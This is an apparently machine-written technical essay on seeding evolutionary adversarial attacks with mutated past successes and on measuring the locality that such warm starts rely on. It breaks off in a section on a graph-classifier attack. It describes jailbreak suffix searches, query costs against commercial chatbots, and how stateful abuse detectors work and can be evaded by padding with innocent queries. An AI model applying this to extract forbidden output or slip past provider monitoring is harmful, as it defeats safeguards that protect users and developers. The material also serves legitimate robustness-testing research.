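# Starting evolutionary attack searches from mutated past successes: the method and the locality assumption behind it

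## How evolutionary search finds adversarial inputs, and what a warm start changes

An adversarial input is one built or altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. The textbook case is a photograph of a dog with faint noise added, which a person still sees as a dog but a classifier labels as another animal. Other examples are a social network with one link moved, an email with a few odd words at the end, and a request worded so that a chatbot answers what it should refuse (a "jailbreak"). Attackers look for such inputs to use them, and testers face the same search problem when they try to find a model's failures first.

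*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives a standard definition of an adversarial input. Given a model $f$, a distance measure $d$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, an altered version $x'$ of an ordinary input $x$ is adversarial if $d(x,x')<\varepsilon$ and $f(x)\neq f(x')$. The distance limit is meant to keep the correct answer the same, since an image of a dog with a little noise added still shows a dog. Jailbreaks fit this definition less well, because the wording can differ greatly from the original request as long as the meaning stays the same, and success means that the model produces output its developer has forbidden.

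### Attacking a model through queries alone

Someone who holds a model's weights can compute how a small change in each part of the input affects the output, and follow that gradient towards an adversarial input. Outsiders usually cannot do this with a commercial model. They can instead query the target model (the model under attack or test) by sending it one input, then use the output to decide what to send next.

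The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts query-only attacks by whether the model returns confidence scores or just its final label. Attacks that see only the label can need far more queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier report a wrong class that they had picked in advance. This took a median of 11,550 queries when they could see the probabilities of all classes. It took 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and about 2.7 million with only the top label. Methods have improved since then, and NIST reports that recent ones typically need under 1,000 queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that forcing one particular class from labels alone still takes 10,000 to 50,000.

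Whether that is a lot depends on the price per query. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues cited an image-screening service that charged $2.40 per thousand queries, so a million-query attack would cost $2,400. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports an attack that uses 121 queries per image, at a cost of about $0.15 on GPT-5 and $0.21 on Gemini-3.5-Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Their 2,000 queries cost about ten cents and took about two minutes, so each query was some 25 to 35 times cheaper than on the larger models. Both 2026 attacks cost little for a single input, but attacking ten thousand images would cost roughly $1,500 to $2,100 at the larger models' rates.

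Attackers are often limited less by money than by the provider's restrictions, though. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points to quotas and rate limits on commercial models, and to abuse detection that can end in a suspended account. Evolutionary search is exposed to detection because it improves an input step by step, and so sends many near-copies of it. Chen and colleagues built a defence that looks for these near-copies. It stores each account's recent queries, measures how far a new query is from its nearest neighbours among them, and flags the account when the average distance is too small. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a check on whether the model's successive answers are correlated in time. Its detector reached a true positive rate of 1.00 against several standard image attacks, with a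 false alarm rate of 6% or below. Padding an attack with innocent-looking queries to avoid detection adds to its total cost, as *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out.

### One generation of the search

An evolutionary search holds a set of candidate inputs, its population, and improves the set in rounds called generations. It needs an attack score, a number for how close an input comes to making the target model fail, where higher means stronger. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used

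$$s(x') = \log f(x')_t - \log \sum_{c \neq t} f(x')_c$$

where $f(x')_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$, and $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants. The score passes zero once the model gives $t$ more than half of the total probability.

As a toy example, suppose a classifier with only two labels, "cat" and "dog", correctly labels a photograph "cat". The attacker can make each of six pixels slightly brighter (+) or slightly darker (−). The attack score is the probability of "dog", so any score above 0.5 is a success. The search begins with four random patterns of + and − and uses one query to score each.

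| Candidate | Pattern | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| A | + + − + − − | 0.31 |
| B | − + + − − + | 0.12 |
| C | + − − + + − | 0.22 |
| D | − − + − + + | 0.08 |

Selection favours high scores, so A and C become parents, and A also goes into the next generation unchanged. Mutation then makes a small change to a parent. Flipping the third pixel of A gives a child that scores 0.27, and flipping the first pixel of C gives one that scores 0.15. Recombination, which some searches leave out, joins parts of two parents. Joining the first half of A to the second half of C gives + + − + + −. Mutation then flips the last pixel to give + + − + + +, which scores 0.44. In the replacement step, A and the three children form the new population, and B, C and D drop out. The search has now used seven queries and raised its best score from 0.31 to 0.44, and it repeats these steps with the new population.

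Real attacks differ from the toy example in their details. Alzantot and colleagues carry over only the best candidate, choose parents at random with better odds for higher scores, and clip every child to stay within the permitted distance of the original image. They kept the population at six. A larger one needed fewer generations but more queries in total, because every member requires a query. Liu and colleagues make 64 new candidates each generation and keep the best 16 of parents and children together. Identical requests to Jev return probabilities that vary with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04, so the toy example's gap between 0.31 and 0.27 would be weak evidence of a real difference. Liu and colleagues therefore queried each promising candidate three more times before accepting it.

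### Random start and warm start

The loop does not specify where the first four patterns come from. Traditionally they are random (*MultiGA*, 2025), within the region the attacker may use. Alzantot and colleagues, for instance, add random noise to the original image and stay within its neighbourhood.

A warm start changes only this opening step. The search fills the first population with seeds, which are earlier inputs that scored well, or with mutations of them. The idea is much older than its use against neural networks. *On the Benefits of Inoculation, an Example in Train Scheduling* recommends building the first population around a known good solution whenever one exists, and names premature convergence and population diversity as the issues to watch.

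The toy example shows both the benefit and the risk of a warm start. Suppose the pattern + + − + + + has already fooled the classifier on a different cat photograph. A warm start begins with this pattern and three one-pixel mutations of it. On the new photograph the pattern scores 0.44, so the search reaches in four queries the score that the random start reached in seven. But the four candidates agree on nearly every pixel, so recombination can produce almost nothing new. The random population scored lower but was more varied. If the warm start's pattern is a local optimum, better than all its neighbours but not the best available, the search can leave it only by mutation, through candidates that score worse.

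A warm start assumes locality, meaning that inputs a small mutation apart tend to have similar attack scores. Without locality, mutations of a strong input would be no better than random candidates. Any further assumptions depend on where the seeds come from.

### Three sources of seeds

Some searches take their seeds from earlier queries in the same attack. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, do this for models that classify graphs, and they state the locality assumption outright. The target model, the original input and the goal all stay the same, so a seed's recorded score is its score on the problem at hand. Locality is the only thing such a start needs. (Their evolutionary search consults a surrogate, a cheap model of the attack score that they fit to past queries, and sends only the graphs it picks out to the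 target model.)

Other seeds are past successes on different inputs or requests. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) describes a search for a suffix, a string added to the end of a request, that makes a chatbot comply. The search first finds a suffix for a request on which the model is easy to jailbreak, then starts from that suffix on other requests. Its optimiser uses gradients rather than evolution, but the choice of starting point is the same. Liu and colleagues similarly began all their searches on nine collections of documents from the strongest seed of an earlier round of searches on emails.

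This kind of reuse needs transfer as well as locality. An attack transfers when it was made for one request, input or model and also works, at least partly, on another. The seed scored well on the old problem, but it must keep some of that strength on the new one, and the inputs near it must be strong there too. Either condition can fail without the other. Transfer doesn't have to be complete, because a seed that fails on the new input may still be closer to a success than a random candidate is.

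The third source is successful attacks on other models. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) computed adversarial images on local models whose weights they had, then used the images that failed on the target model as starting points for a query attack. They reasoned that models for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes, so even a failed image should be closer to succeeding than the original. On ImageNet photographs, only 3.4% of the images from local models fooled the target unchanged, but the combined attack succeeded on nearly all. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* reports a similar gain from starting an existing query attack with a perturbation made on another model, which cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350.

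### What to ask of each experiment

Locality depends on the mutation, because the mutation determines which inputs count as neighbours. The same inputs can look smooth under one kind of mutation and rugged (scores vary sharply between neighbours) under another. On ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues defined their noise on a coarser grid than the image, so that one change altered a whole patch of pixels, and they reduced the mutation rate when progress stalled. Together the two changes cut the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081 without changing the seeds.

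Reports of a warm-started search should also describe where the seeds came from and how much of the first population they fill. Friedrich and Wagner (2014) recount an earlier study that varied the seeded share from 25% to 75% in *Seeding the Initial Population of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms*. Seeding with good known solutions clearly helped on the travelling salesman problem but not on job-shop scheduling. A population made entirely of seeds was not reliably good on either problem.

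Two attacks are comparable only at the same number of queries, and the winner can depend on that number. He et al. compared TAP, in which a language model rewrites the prompt, with Best-of-N, which repeatedly sends random variations of it. On one open model, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five queries, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after a hundred. A search with a warm start could easily show the same pattern, leading at first and then falling behind.

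Making seeds also takes computation. Friedrich and Wagner studied numerical test functions rather than attacks, but their accounting is worth copying. When they gave seeded and random runs equal budgets and ignored the computation used to make the seeds, seeding almost always did better. When they deducted that computation, the results were mixed, and one of the algorithms that gained most had 28 statistically significant improvements and 21 significant losses. Ignoring the computation is fair if many later searches share the same seeds, but hard to defend for a single attack.

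To isolate the effect of a warm start, an experiment must run the same search from seeds and from random candidates, with nothing else changed. Liu and colleagues found that their seed text flipped no answers on the nine document collections by itself, whereas searches that began from it flipped 58 of 180. This shows that the search helped, but not whether it would have worked as well from a random string of words.

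A further complication is that some borrowed attacks work at once. Suya and colleagues report that their combined method cut the mean number of queries by over 75% on two smaller image collections, but this average appears to include images on which the borrowed example succeeded without any search. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, the attack succeeded on half of the images within 12 queries. If the average of 2,350 covers the same images, the other half needed about 4,700 queries each. That is still well below 10,522, which suggests that the borrowed start helped even when it was not already close to succeeding, although these harder images may have needed more than 10,522 queries without it.

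## The locality assumption and how to measure it

The locality assumption has no definite meaning until someone defines which inputs count as close. A search landscape provides this definition and has three parts: a set $X$ of inputs that the search may use, a neighbourhood $N(x)$ of every input one mutation away from $x$, and the attack score $s(x)$. In the toy example of the six-pixel photograph, $X$ contains $2^6 = 64$ patterns, each pattern has six neighbours if a mutation flips one pixel, and $s$ is the probability of "dog". Researchers usually picture the score as height, so a local optimum is a peak and a region of equal scores is a plateau.

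### The mutation is part of the landscape

An extreme example shows how strongly locality depends on the choice of mutation. Suppose a pattern scores 1 if it has an even number of + signs and 0 otherwise. Flipping one pixel always changes the score, so neighbouring patterns always have different scores. If each mutation flips two pixels instead, the score never changes, so the landscape is flat. It is also split into two halves, because no series of double flips leads from an even pattern to an odd one.

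Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2019) give a less contrived example in *Human search in a fitness landscape*. They mapped one scoring function on eight-bit strings under three definitions of a neighbour. Single flips gave a patchy landscape. Double flips split it into two halves, one smoother than the other. Reading each string as a binary number and making consecutive numbers neighbours produced a very rugged curve. So a measurement made with one kind of mutation doesn't carry over to a search that uses another.

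### Why a search has to assume something

Under the no-free-lunch theorem (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), all searches that never query the same input twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible assignments of scores to inputs. If every assignment of scores to the 64 patterns were equally likely, knowing that pattern A scores 0.31 would not help predict the score of a pattern one pixel away, and a warm start would give no advantage.

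A sharper version identifies exactly which collections of scoring functions have this property. Take any function in the collection and shuffle its scores among the inputs. If every possible shuffle is also in the collection, mathematicians call the collection closed under permutation. When all its functions are equally likely, all searches have the same average performance if and only if the collection is closed in this sense. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of queries such a search needs to hit one of $n$ successes:

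$$\frac{|X|+1}{n+1}$$

With 64 patterns and three successes this is 65/4, or about 16 queries, however clever the search.

Closed collections are rare. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, by Igel and Toussaint, derives a formula for how many there are. For functions that give each of eight inputs a score of 0 or 1, the formula yields 511 closed collections out of roughly $10^{77}$. But Igel and Toussaint note that this count proves little, since the few closed collections might be the ones that matter in practice. Their stronger argument concerns neighbouring inputs. Some function in the collection has the widest gap between its best and worst scores. If neighbouring inputs differ by less than that gap in every function in the collection, then shuffling this function so that its best and worst inputs become neighbours produces a function outside the collection,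 and the collection is not closed. A cap on the number of local optima has the same effect. Such a cap excludes functions like the even-or-odd function above, which has as many local optima under single flips as a function on bit strings can have.

This weak form of locality implies that some searches do better than others, because the theorem no longer applies, but it does not show that mutating good inputs is one of the better searches. In *The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search*, Wallace and Aleti (2020) looked for conditions under which mutating good inputs does help, and found that similar scores among neighbours are necessary but insufficient. Good inputs must also become rarer towards the top of the scale. They also assume that neighbourhoods have no built-in bias towards better or worse inputs. They then prove that when an input's score is more than halfway from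 the most common score to the best, a neighbour is more likely than a random input to improve on it.

The second condition matters because a neighbour with a similar score has a fair chance of being slightly better than its parent, whatever the parent's score, while a random input's chance depends on how many better inputs there are. Few inputs are better than a strong parent, so a neighbour is more likely to improve on it than a random input is, but a random input may well be more likely to improve on a weak parent. A warm start therefore needs seeds that score well on the new problem.

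### Measuring locality along a random walk

The oldest common measure, which Weinberger introduced in 1990, uses a random walk. Start from a random input, mutate it, mutate the result, and continue, querying the score at each step and accepting every mutation whether it helps or not. The autocorrelation at lag $k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ steps apart:

$$\rho(k)=\frac{E[s(x_t)\,s(x_{t+k})]-E[s(x_t)]\,E[s(x_{t+k})]}{\operatorname{var}(s(x_t))}$$

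A value of $\rho(1)$ near 1 means that an input's score is a good guide to the score of its mutant, and a value near 0 means that it is no guide at all. Verel, Collard and Clergue (2007), in *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality*, summarise the decay by the correlation length

$$\tau=-\frac{1}{\ln\rho(1)}$$

which is about 9.5 steps for $\rho(1)=0.9$ and 1.4 steps for $\rho(1)=0.5$. If the correlation falls by the same factor at every step, $\tau$ is the number of mutations after which it has dropped to $1/e$, or 37%.

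In practice, the tester estimates $\rho(1)$ from a finite walk by multiplying each score's deviation from the walk's average by the next score's deviation, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared deviations. A walk that scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 gives 0.4. The same scores in the order 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 give −0.7. The steady climb reaches only 0.4 because the walk is so short, and even walks of a few dozen queries can make a landscape look more rugged than it is.

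A long walk has a different weakness because it spends most of its steps among ordinary inputs. A landscape might be smooth there and jagged around its few strong attacks, or the reverse, and the average would not show the difference. Rodrigues, Silva and Vanneschi (2020), in *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution*, replaced the random walk with a "selective" one that generates three random neighbours at each step and moves to the best. This takes three queries per step but stays closer to the regions that an evolutionary search visits. For a warm start, the obvious variant is to begin the walks at the seeds.

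Plateaus are a bigger problem, because autocorrelation can be high both when scores change gradually and when they stay flat except for one sudden jump. Suppose the first 500 inputs on a walk of 1,000 score 0 and the other 500 score 1. The estimated $\rho(1)$ is 0.997, which looks like nearly perfect locality. Yet only one of the 999 mutations changed the score, and until then the scores gave the search no direction. Attack scores can easily behave like this, for example when the target model returns only its final label, because almost every small change then gets the same score.

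Landscape studies therefore often report both ruggedness and neutrality, the extent to which mutations leave the score unchanged. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026) uses both to compare encodings of the same problem. A simple measure of neutrality is the longest run of equal scores as a share of the walk, which is 50% in the cliff example.

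Inputs on a plateau have equal scores, but their neighbours' scores can differ. Verel and colleagues call this evolvability, and one of their measures of it is the highest score among an input's neighbours. They walked along plateaus in random logic problems, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible, and found that evolvability was correlated from step to step, with a correlation length of about 2 in problems with 16 variables and about 5 in problems with 64. A seed pool of attacks recorded only as successes is also a plateau, so some of the attacks may have much better neighbours than others.

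### Distance to the best input, and differences between pairs

Neighbours can have similar scores while the slopes lead away from the best input. Jones and Forrest's fitness-distance correlation tests for this. For a sample of $m$ inputs, it correlates each score $s_i$ with the distance $d_i$ to the best input:

$$\varrho=\frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(s_i-\bar s)(d_i-\bar d)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_d}$$

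Here $\bar s$ and $\bar d$ are averages, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_d$ are standard deviations. Higher scores are better, so a helpful landscape has a negative value because scores rise as the distance shrinks. Jones and Forrest class a problem as straightforward at −0.15 or below, misleading at 0.15 or above, and difficult in between, where distance and score are only weakly correlated.

*Contexts Matter* (2024), a study of automatic fairness testing of deep-learning systems, shows why both kinds of measure are useful. When the system under test had poorly tuned settings, testing became harder. The landscape was about as rugged as before, by correlation length, but the fitness-distance correlation showed that the scores no longer guided the search. When the training data was biased, the landscape was smoother, the scores guided the search better, and testing became easier.

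The measure requires knowing the best input in advance. An attacker who knew it would not need to search, so the measure is mostly useful for studying landscapes afterwards, or on small problems that researchers can enumerate. Using the best attack found so far as a stand-in is risky, because a model usually has many adversarial inputs. Suppose the six-pixel classifier has two perfect attacks that are exact opposites, and the score falls steadily with distance from the nearer one. Climbing works from any starting pattern, but the correlation between score and distance to just one of the attacks is exactly zero over the 64 patterns, because every pattern far from one attack is close to the other. Vuculescu and colleagues add that the measure was not designed to capture plateaus, so a value near zero can come from flat regions as well as from ruggedness.

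The semivariogram needs neither a walk nor a known optimum, only a collection of inputs that the tester has already scored. Sort the pairs of inputs by distance, and let $P_d$ be the pairs about $d$ apart. Then

$$\gamma(d)=\frac{1}{2|P_d|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_d}(s_i-s_j)^2$$

is half the average squared difference in score at that distance. On a landscape with locality it is small for close pairs and grows until it levels off, at the distance where one input's score no longer helps to predict the other's. If the scores have the same mean and variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere, it carries the same information as autocorrelation, because $\gamma(d)=\sigma^2(1-\rho(d))$.

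*SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving written prompts, uses the semivariogram instead of the usual autocorrelation formula because prompts tend to form clusters, one per strategy, with different average scores. The autocorrelation formula compares every prompt with a single overall average, which produced spurious negative values on such data. The semivariogram avoids this by using score differences between pairs of prompts. *SAGE* then fits the curve $\rho(d)=e^{-d/a}$, where a larger $a$ means that scores stay similar over greater distances. This curve can never be negative, so the fit would miss a landscape like the even-or-odd one, where neighbours' scores systematically differ.

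*SAGE* measures distance as the angle between numerical representations of the prompts, not as the number of mutations between them. Prompts separated by a small angle may well have similar scores, but this helps a search only if its mutations produce prompts that close to the original. Anyone who uses a semivariogram to justify a warm start should also measure how far one mutation moves an input.

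### Do the measures predict success?

Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025) tested landscape measures on a large scale in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, a software-testing study of 7,029 branches in 23 web services. A branch is one outcome of a condition in a program's code, and the search looks for inputs that make the program take that branch. If the condition is "x equals 42", the distance between x and 42 makes a good score, and small changes to x lead smoothly to the target. If the condition only checks a yes-or-no flag, the score is flat until the search hits the target by luck. The researchers ran a random walk and an evolutionary search 30 times each, with 1,000 evaluations per run, and computed six landscape measures from the walks.

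Autocorrelation predicted success in the wrong direction. Its rank correlation with the success rate was −0.58, so branches whose landscapes scored as smoother tended to be harder to reach. This happened because the landscapes had large plateaus. On average, the longest flat stretch took up 82% of a walk. All six measures had correlations with the success rate of about 0.6 in magnitude, which suggests that they were largely measuring the same flatness.

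The study replicated earlier work by Albunian and colleagues on unit tests, which call a program's functions directly. Both studies sorted branches by which method reached them in at least half of its runs:

| Reached reliably by | Autocorrelation, web services | Longest flat stretch, web services | Autocorrelation, unit tests | Longest flat stretch, unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 0.76 | 65% | 0.65 | 11% |
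| Evolutionary search only | 0.91 | 92% | 0.83 | 13% |
| Random walk only | 0.79 | 64% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Neither | 0.98 | 98% | 0.90 | 52% |

Part of the link between flatness and failure is almost true by definition, since random mutation can easily reach a branch whose score it often changes. The unit tests are more relevant to a warm start. Their first two groups have equally little flat ground, but the branches that only the evolutionary search reached have higher autocorrelation, as expected if locality gives a guided search its advantage over a random one. However, this compares only group averages, and on the web services flatness outweighs any such effect.

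Rodrigues and colleagues got a result in the expected direction when they evolved designs for image-recognition networks. They used three kinds of mutation, which changed the network's layers, the layers' settings, or the training settings. On a collection of handwritten digits, autocorrelation was clearly positive for the two mutations that changed settings, and most searches with them went well. Autocorrelation was lower for the mutation that changed layers, and searches with it were more erratic. The researchers were using autocorrelation to compare mutations on one problem, which is perhaps its safest use because the scoring is the same throughout. But the evidence is only ten 30-step walks and ten searches for each mutation.

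A borrowed seed also needs good solutions to transfer between landscapes, which no measure of a single landscape covers. Huang, Mao and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems*, measured over 86 million configurations of a compiler, a web server and a database under 32 workloads, which gave them nearly complete maps. Performance was only weakly correlated even between neighbouring configurations, but the top 1% formed clusters, typically thousands per map. Workloads shared very few of their top configurations. When a top configuration for one workload was used on another, it dropped by an average of 43 percentile points for the compiler and 51 for the web server.

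Huang and colleagues also used the compiler maps to test a warm start directly. They ran simulated annealing, a search that changes one candidate at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one, from a top-1% configuration of the most similar other workload. It improved much faster than the same search from an ordinary start but ended no better. The borrowed start thus sped up the search even though average autocorrelation was low. It is less surprising that the final result was no better, because this search reached similar results from almost any starting point.

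### How far to mutate: an illustration

The following model is illustrative and does not describe any real attack. Suppose the scores of a parent and its mutant are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation $\rho$. The more drastic the mutation, the lower $\rho$ is, and $\rho=0$ amounts to drawing a new input at random. For a parent with score $p$, the mutant's score is then normal with mean $\rho p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Let the parent be a good seed, with a score 2 standard deviations above the mean.

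| Correlation $\rho$ | Mutant's average score | Chance of beating the parent (above 2) | Chance of a large gain (above 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 44% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 32% | 0.3% |
| 0.67 | 1.33 | 19% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 12% | 1.0% |
| 0 (random input) | 0 | 2.3% | 0.13% |

In every row, the average mutant scores lower than its parent. This is regression to the mean, and it is compatible with locality. At $\rho=0.9$, a mutant is still 14 times as likely as a random input to score above 2. A tester who mutates a strong seed a few times and sees mostly weaker results has therefore learned very little about whether the warm start is working.

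The smallest mutation gives the best chance of some improvement and the smallest average loss, but it is poor at finding large gains. The chance of a score above 3 is higher at $\rho=0.5$ than at 0.9, and it is highest in between. In this model, a parent scoring $p$ is most likely to produce a child scoring above a target $t$ in a single mutation when $\rho=p/t$, which is 2/3 here. The best mutation is therefore larger for more distant targets. If one mutation has $\rho=0.9$ and each further mutation multiplies the correlation by 0.9, four mutations give a correlation of about 0.66, so making four changes at once would be close to ideal for this jump.

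A search can succeed in several steps, since an improved mutant becomes the next parent. Wallace (2021), in *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search*, calculated both the gain from a single query and the length of a whole search for an abstract problem with 200 equally common score levels, limiting how many levels apart neighbours could be. From 30 levels below the best, one random query gained 2.32 levels on average. One query to a neighbour gained only 0.33 levels if neighbours differed by at most one level, but 5.81 if they could differ by up to 50. A whole search from 50 levels below the best to the best level needed the fewest queries with an intermediate limit. It took 30 queries on average with a limit of ten levels, compared with 150 with a limit of one, 56 with a limit of 50, and 200 with random queries.

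Small steps can still be faster over a long search. When Wallace made good scores exponentially rarer towards the top, a search limited to steps of one level needed about 39,000 queries, while one limited to five levels needed about 59 billion. Near the top, nearly all the inputs within five levels are worse, so large steps almost always lower the score. The model leaves out local optima, which can trap a search that takes only small steps. These results suggest that the right mutation size depends on the query budget and on how quickly strong inputs become rarer as scores rise, and locality alone determines neither.

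### When the scores are noisy

So far the parent's score has been exact. When scores are noisy, choosing the highest measured one favours inputs that were lucky. Suppose true scores vary between candidates with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{true}}$, and each query adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, both normal. If a candidate's measured score is some amount above the average, its expected true lead is that amount times

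$$b=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

When the two variances are equal, $b$ is 0.5, so a seed with a measured lead of 2 has an expected true lead of 1. Its mutants inherit only the true part of the lead, so at $\rho=0.9$ their expected lead is 0.9, compared with 1.8 under the noiseless model. Averaging four queries of the same input cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which raises $b$ to 0.8. If the averaged lead is still 2, the seed's expected true lead rises to 1.6.

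For the commercial model Jev, whose answers vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, the correction depends on the stage of the search. Among random candidates whose true scores have a standard deviation of, for example, 0.2, $b$ is 0.96 and the noise hardly matters. Later, when selection has reduced that standard deviation to about 0.04, $b$ falls to about 0.5, so on average half of a measured lead is noise. The true scores in a pool of past successes may be just as close together, because all the attacks in it had high measured scores. Querying the seeds again before ranking them takes few queries compared with running a search from the wrong one.

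Noise also distorts the measures of locality. It adds to the variance of the scores along a walk but not to the covariance between one step and the next, so the measured autocorrelation is $b$ times the true one. With $b$ at one half, a true $\rho(1)$ of 0.9 appears as 0.45, and the apparent correlation length falls from 9.5 steps to 1.3. A tester could easily conclude, wrongly, that the landscape is too rugged for a warm start. The semivariogram helps to distinguish noise from ruggedness, because for nearly identical inputs it levels out at the noise variance instead of falling to zero. On a walk, a tester can divide the measured $\rho(2)$ by the measured $\rho(1)$, which cancels $b$. If the correlation decays at a constant rate, the result is the true one-step value, here $0.405/0.45=0.9$.

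## Graph classifiers: mutating the best graphs queried so far

A graph consists of nodes joined in pairs by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In a Twitter discussion, the nodes are tweets together with the accounts that posted them, and the edges are replies and retweets. A graph classifier gives the whole graph a single label, such as whether a molecule inhibits HIV or whether a rumour is true. Wan and colleagues' attack, GRABNEL, changes a few edges until the classifier gives the wrong label. Its seeds come from earlier queries in the same attack, so it needs locality but not transfer.

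### One edge at a time

GRABNEL's attack score for a changed graph $G'$ is

$$s(G')=\max_{t\neq y}\,\log f(G')_t-\log f(G')_y$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $f(G')_t$ is the probability that the model gives to label $t$. The score is negative while the model is right, and it passes zero when some wrong label overtakes the correct one. With only two labels, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 yields a score of $\ln(0.3/0.7)$, or about −0.85. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label fixes $t$ instead of taking the maximum.

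The basic change is to flip a pair of nodes, which adds an edge if the pair has none and removes the edge if it has one. PROTEINS, a collection of 1,113 protein graphs with two labels, averages 39 nodes per graph. A graph of that size has 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs, so there are 741 ways to make one flip but about 12 billion ways to make four.

GRABNEL avoids this explosion by working in stages. In each stage, it queries only graphs that are one flip away from a base graph, starting with the original graph. If a stage uses up its queries without success, the highest-scoring graph becomes the new base. The method is greedy, although a later stage can undo an earlier flip. In most of their experiments, Wan and colleagues allowed up to $0.03n^2$ flips on a graph with $n$ nodes, and 40 queries per flip. A 39-node graph would get up to 45 flips and 1,800 queries.

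### The surrogate and expected improvement

GRABNEL chooses its queries by Bayesian optimisation. It fits a surrogate to the scores from earlier queries, uses the surrogate to search for promising candidates, sends the best of them to the target model, and refits the surrogate with the new scores.

The surrogate needs each graph as a list of numbers, which Weisfeiler-Lehman feature extraction provides. This method gives every node a new label that combines its old label with those of its neighbours, then counts how often each new label occurs. For example, in a chain of three nodes labelled A, A and B, the new labels are "A next to A", "A next to A and B" and "B next to A", each with a count of 1. Adding an edge between the two ends of the chain changes the first node's new label to "A next to A and B" and the third's to "B next to A and A", so the counts become 2 and 1. Repeating the procedure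 would take in wider neighbourhoods, but Wan and colleagues found that a single round worked well.

A Bayesian linear regression then predicts the attack score as a weighted sum of these counts and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. A graph can have far more distinct labels than the attack has queries, so the regression shrinks the weights of uninformative labels towards zero. Wan and colleagues compared the regression with a Gaussian process, a more flexible but much slower model, on 20 graphs from each of three datasets. They trained both models on 25 to 100 random one-flip graphs and tested on another 200. The two predicted about equally well in most cases, though the Gaussian process was arguably better on PROTEINS.

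The surrogate has its own measure of similarity between graphs. Two flips at opposite ends of a molecule produce identical counts if their end nodes have the same labels and the same kinds of neighbours. A high score for one flip therefore raises the prediction for similar flips elsewhere, wherever the search of the surrogate begins. The warm start also uses the same past scores, but it affects only which candidates the surrogate evaluates.

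GRABNEL ranks candidates by expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, $s^*$, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(G')=E\left[\max\left(s(G')-s^*,\,0\right)\right]$$

Suppose $s^*$ is −0.5 and the prediction error is normally distributed. A candidate with a predicted score of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.008. A second candidate with a worse predicted score of −1.0 but a standard deviation of 1.0 has an expected improvement of 0.20, so GRABNEL would query it first.

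### Where the search of the surrogate begins

A genetic algorithm looks for the candidates with the highest expected improvement. Wan and colleagues drew part of its starting population from earlier queries, relying on what they call a smoothness assumption, which is that if flipping the pair $(u,v)$ gave a large attack score, flipping another pair that shares a node with it, such as $(u,s)$, is more likely to give one too.

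The starting population has 100 candidates, each one flip away from the base graph. Fifty are made by random flips, and the other fifty are mutants of the three highest-scoring graphs that the attack has queried so far in the current stage. If the attack has made no queries yet, all 100 are random. To mutate a graph in which $(u,v)$ was flipped, the algorithm picks $u$ or $v$ at random and replaces it with a third node. The search then runs ten rounds of evolution, breeding from the candidates with the highest expected improvement and dropping the oldest. It evaluates the surrogate at most 500 times in total. The attack then queries the target model with the five best distinct candidates.

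On a graph with 39 nodes, a seed with the pair $(u,v)$ flipped has 74 possible mutants, 37 that keep $u$ and 37 that keep $v$. The remaining 666 pairs share no node with the seed. A random flip thus has a 10% chance of sharing exactly one node with a given seed, whereas a mutant of that seed always does. If the three seeds have no nodes in common, their mutants cover 210 different pairs, or 28% of the total. A pair that shares one node with a seed appears in the starting population about four times as often as a pair that shares none.

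Counting edits would not produce this neighbourhood, because the graph with $(u,v)$ flipped and the graph with $(u,s)$ flipped differ in two edges, as do any two candidates in the same stage. The smoothness assumption is therefore that some nodes are weak points, and that many flips touching one of them will raise the score. It applies only at short range, since two mutations are enough to get from any pair to any other. On 39 nodes, almost half of a seed's second-generation descendants share no end node with it.

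The seeds may not be especially strong. With 40 queries per stage and five per search, a stage fits at most eight searches, so even the last one picks its three seeds from at most 35 graphs. Under the current-stage rule, the second search of a new stage picks three from only five. Those five should be better than random because the surrogate chose them, but the third-best can easily be an ordinary graph, and so a poor seed.

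### What a bad seed costs

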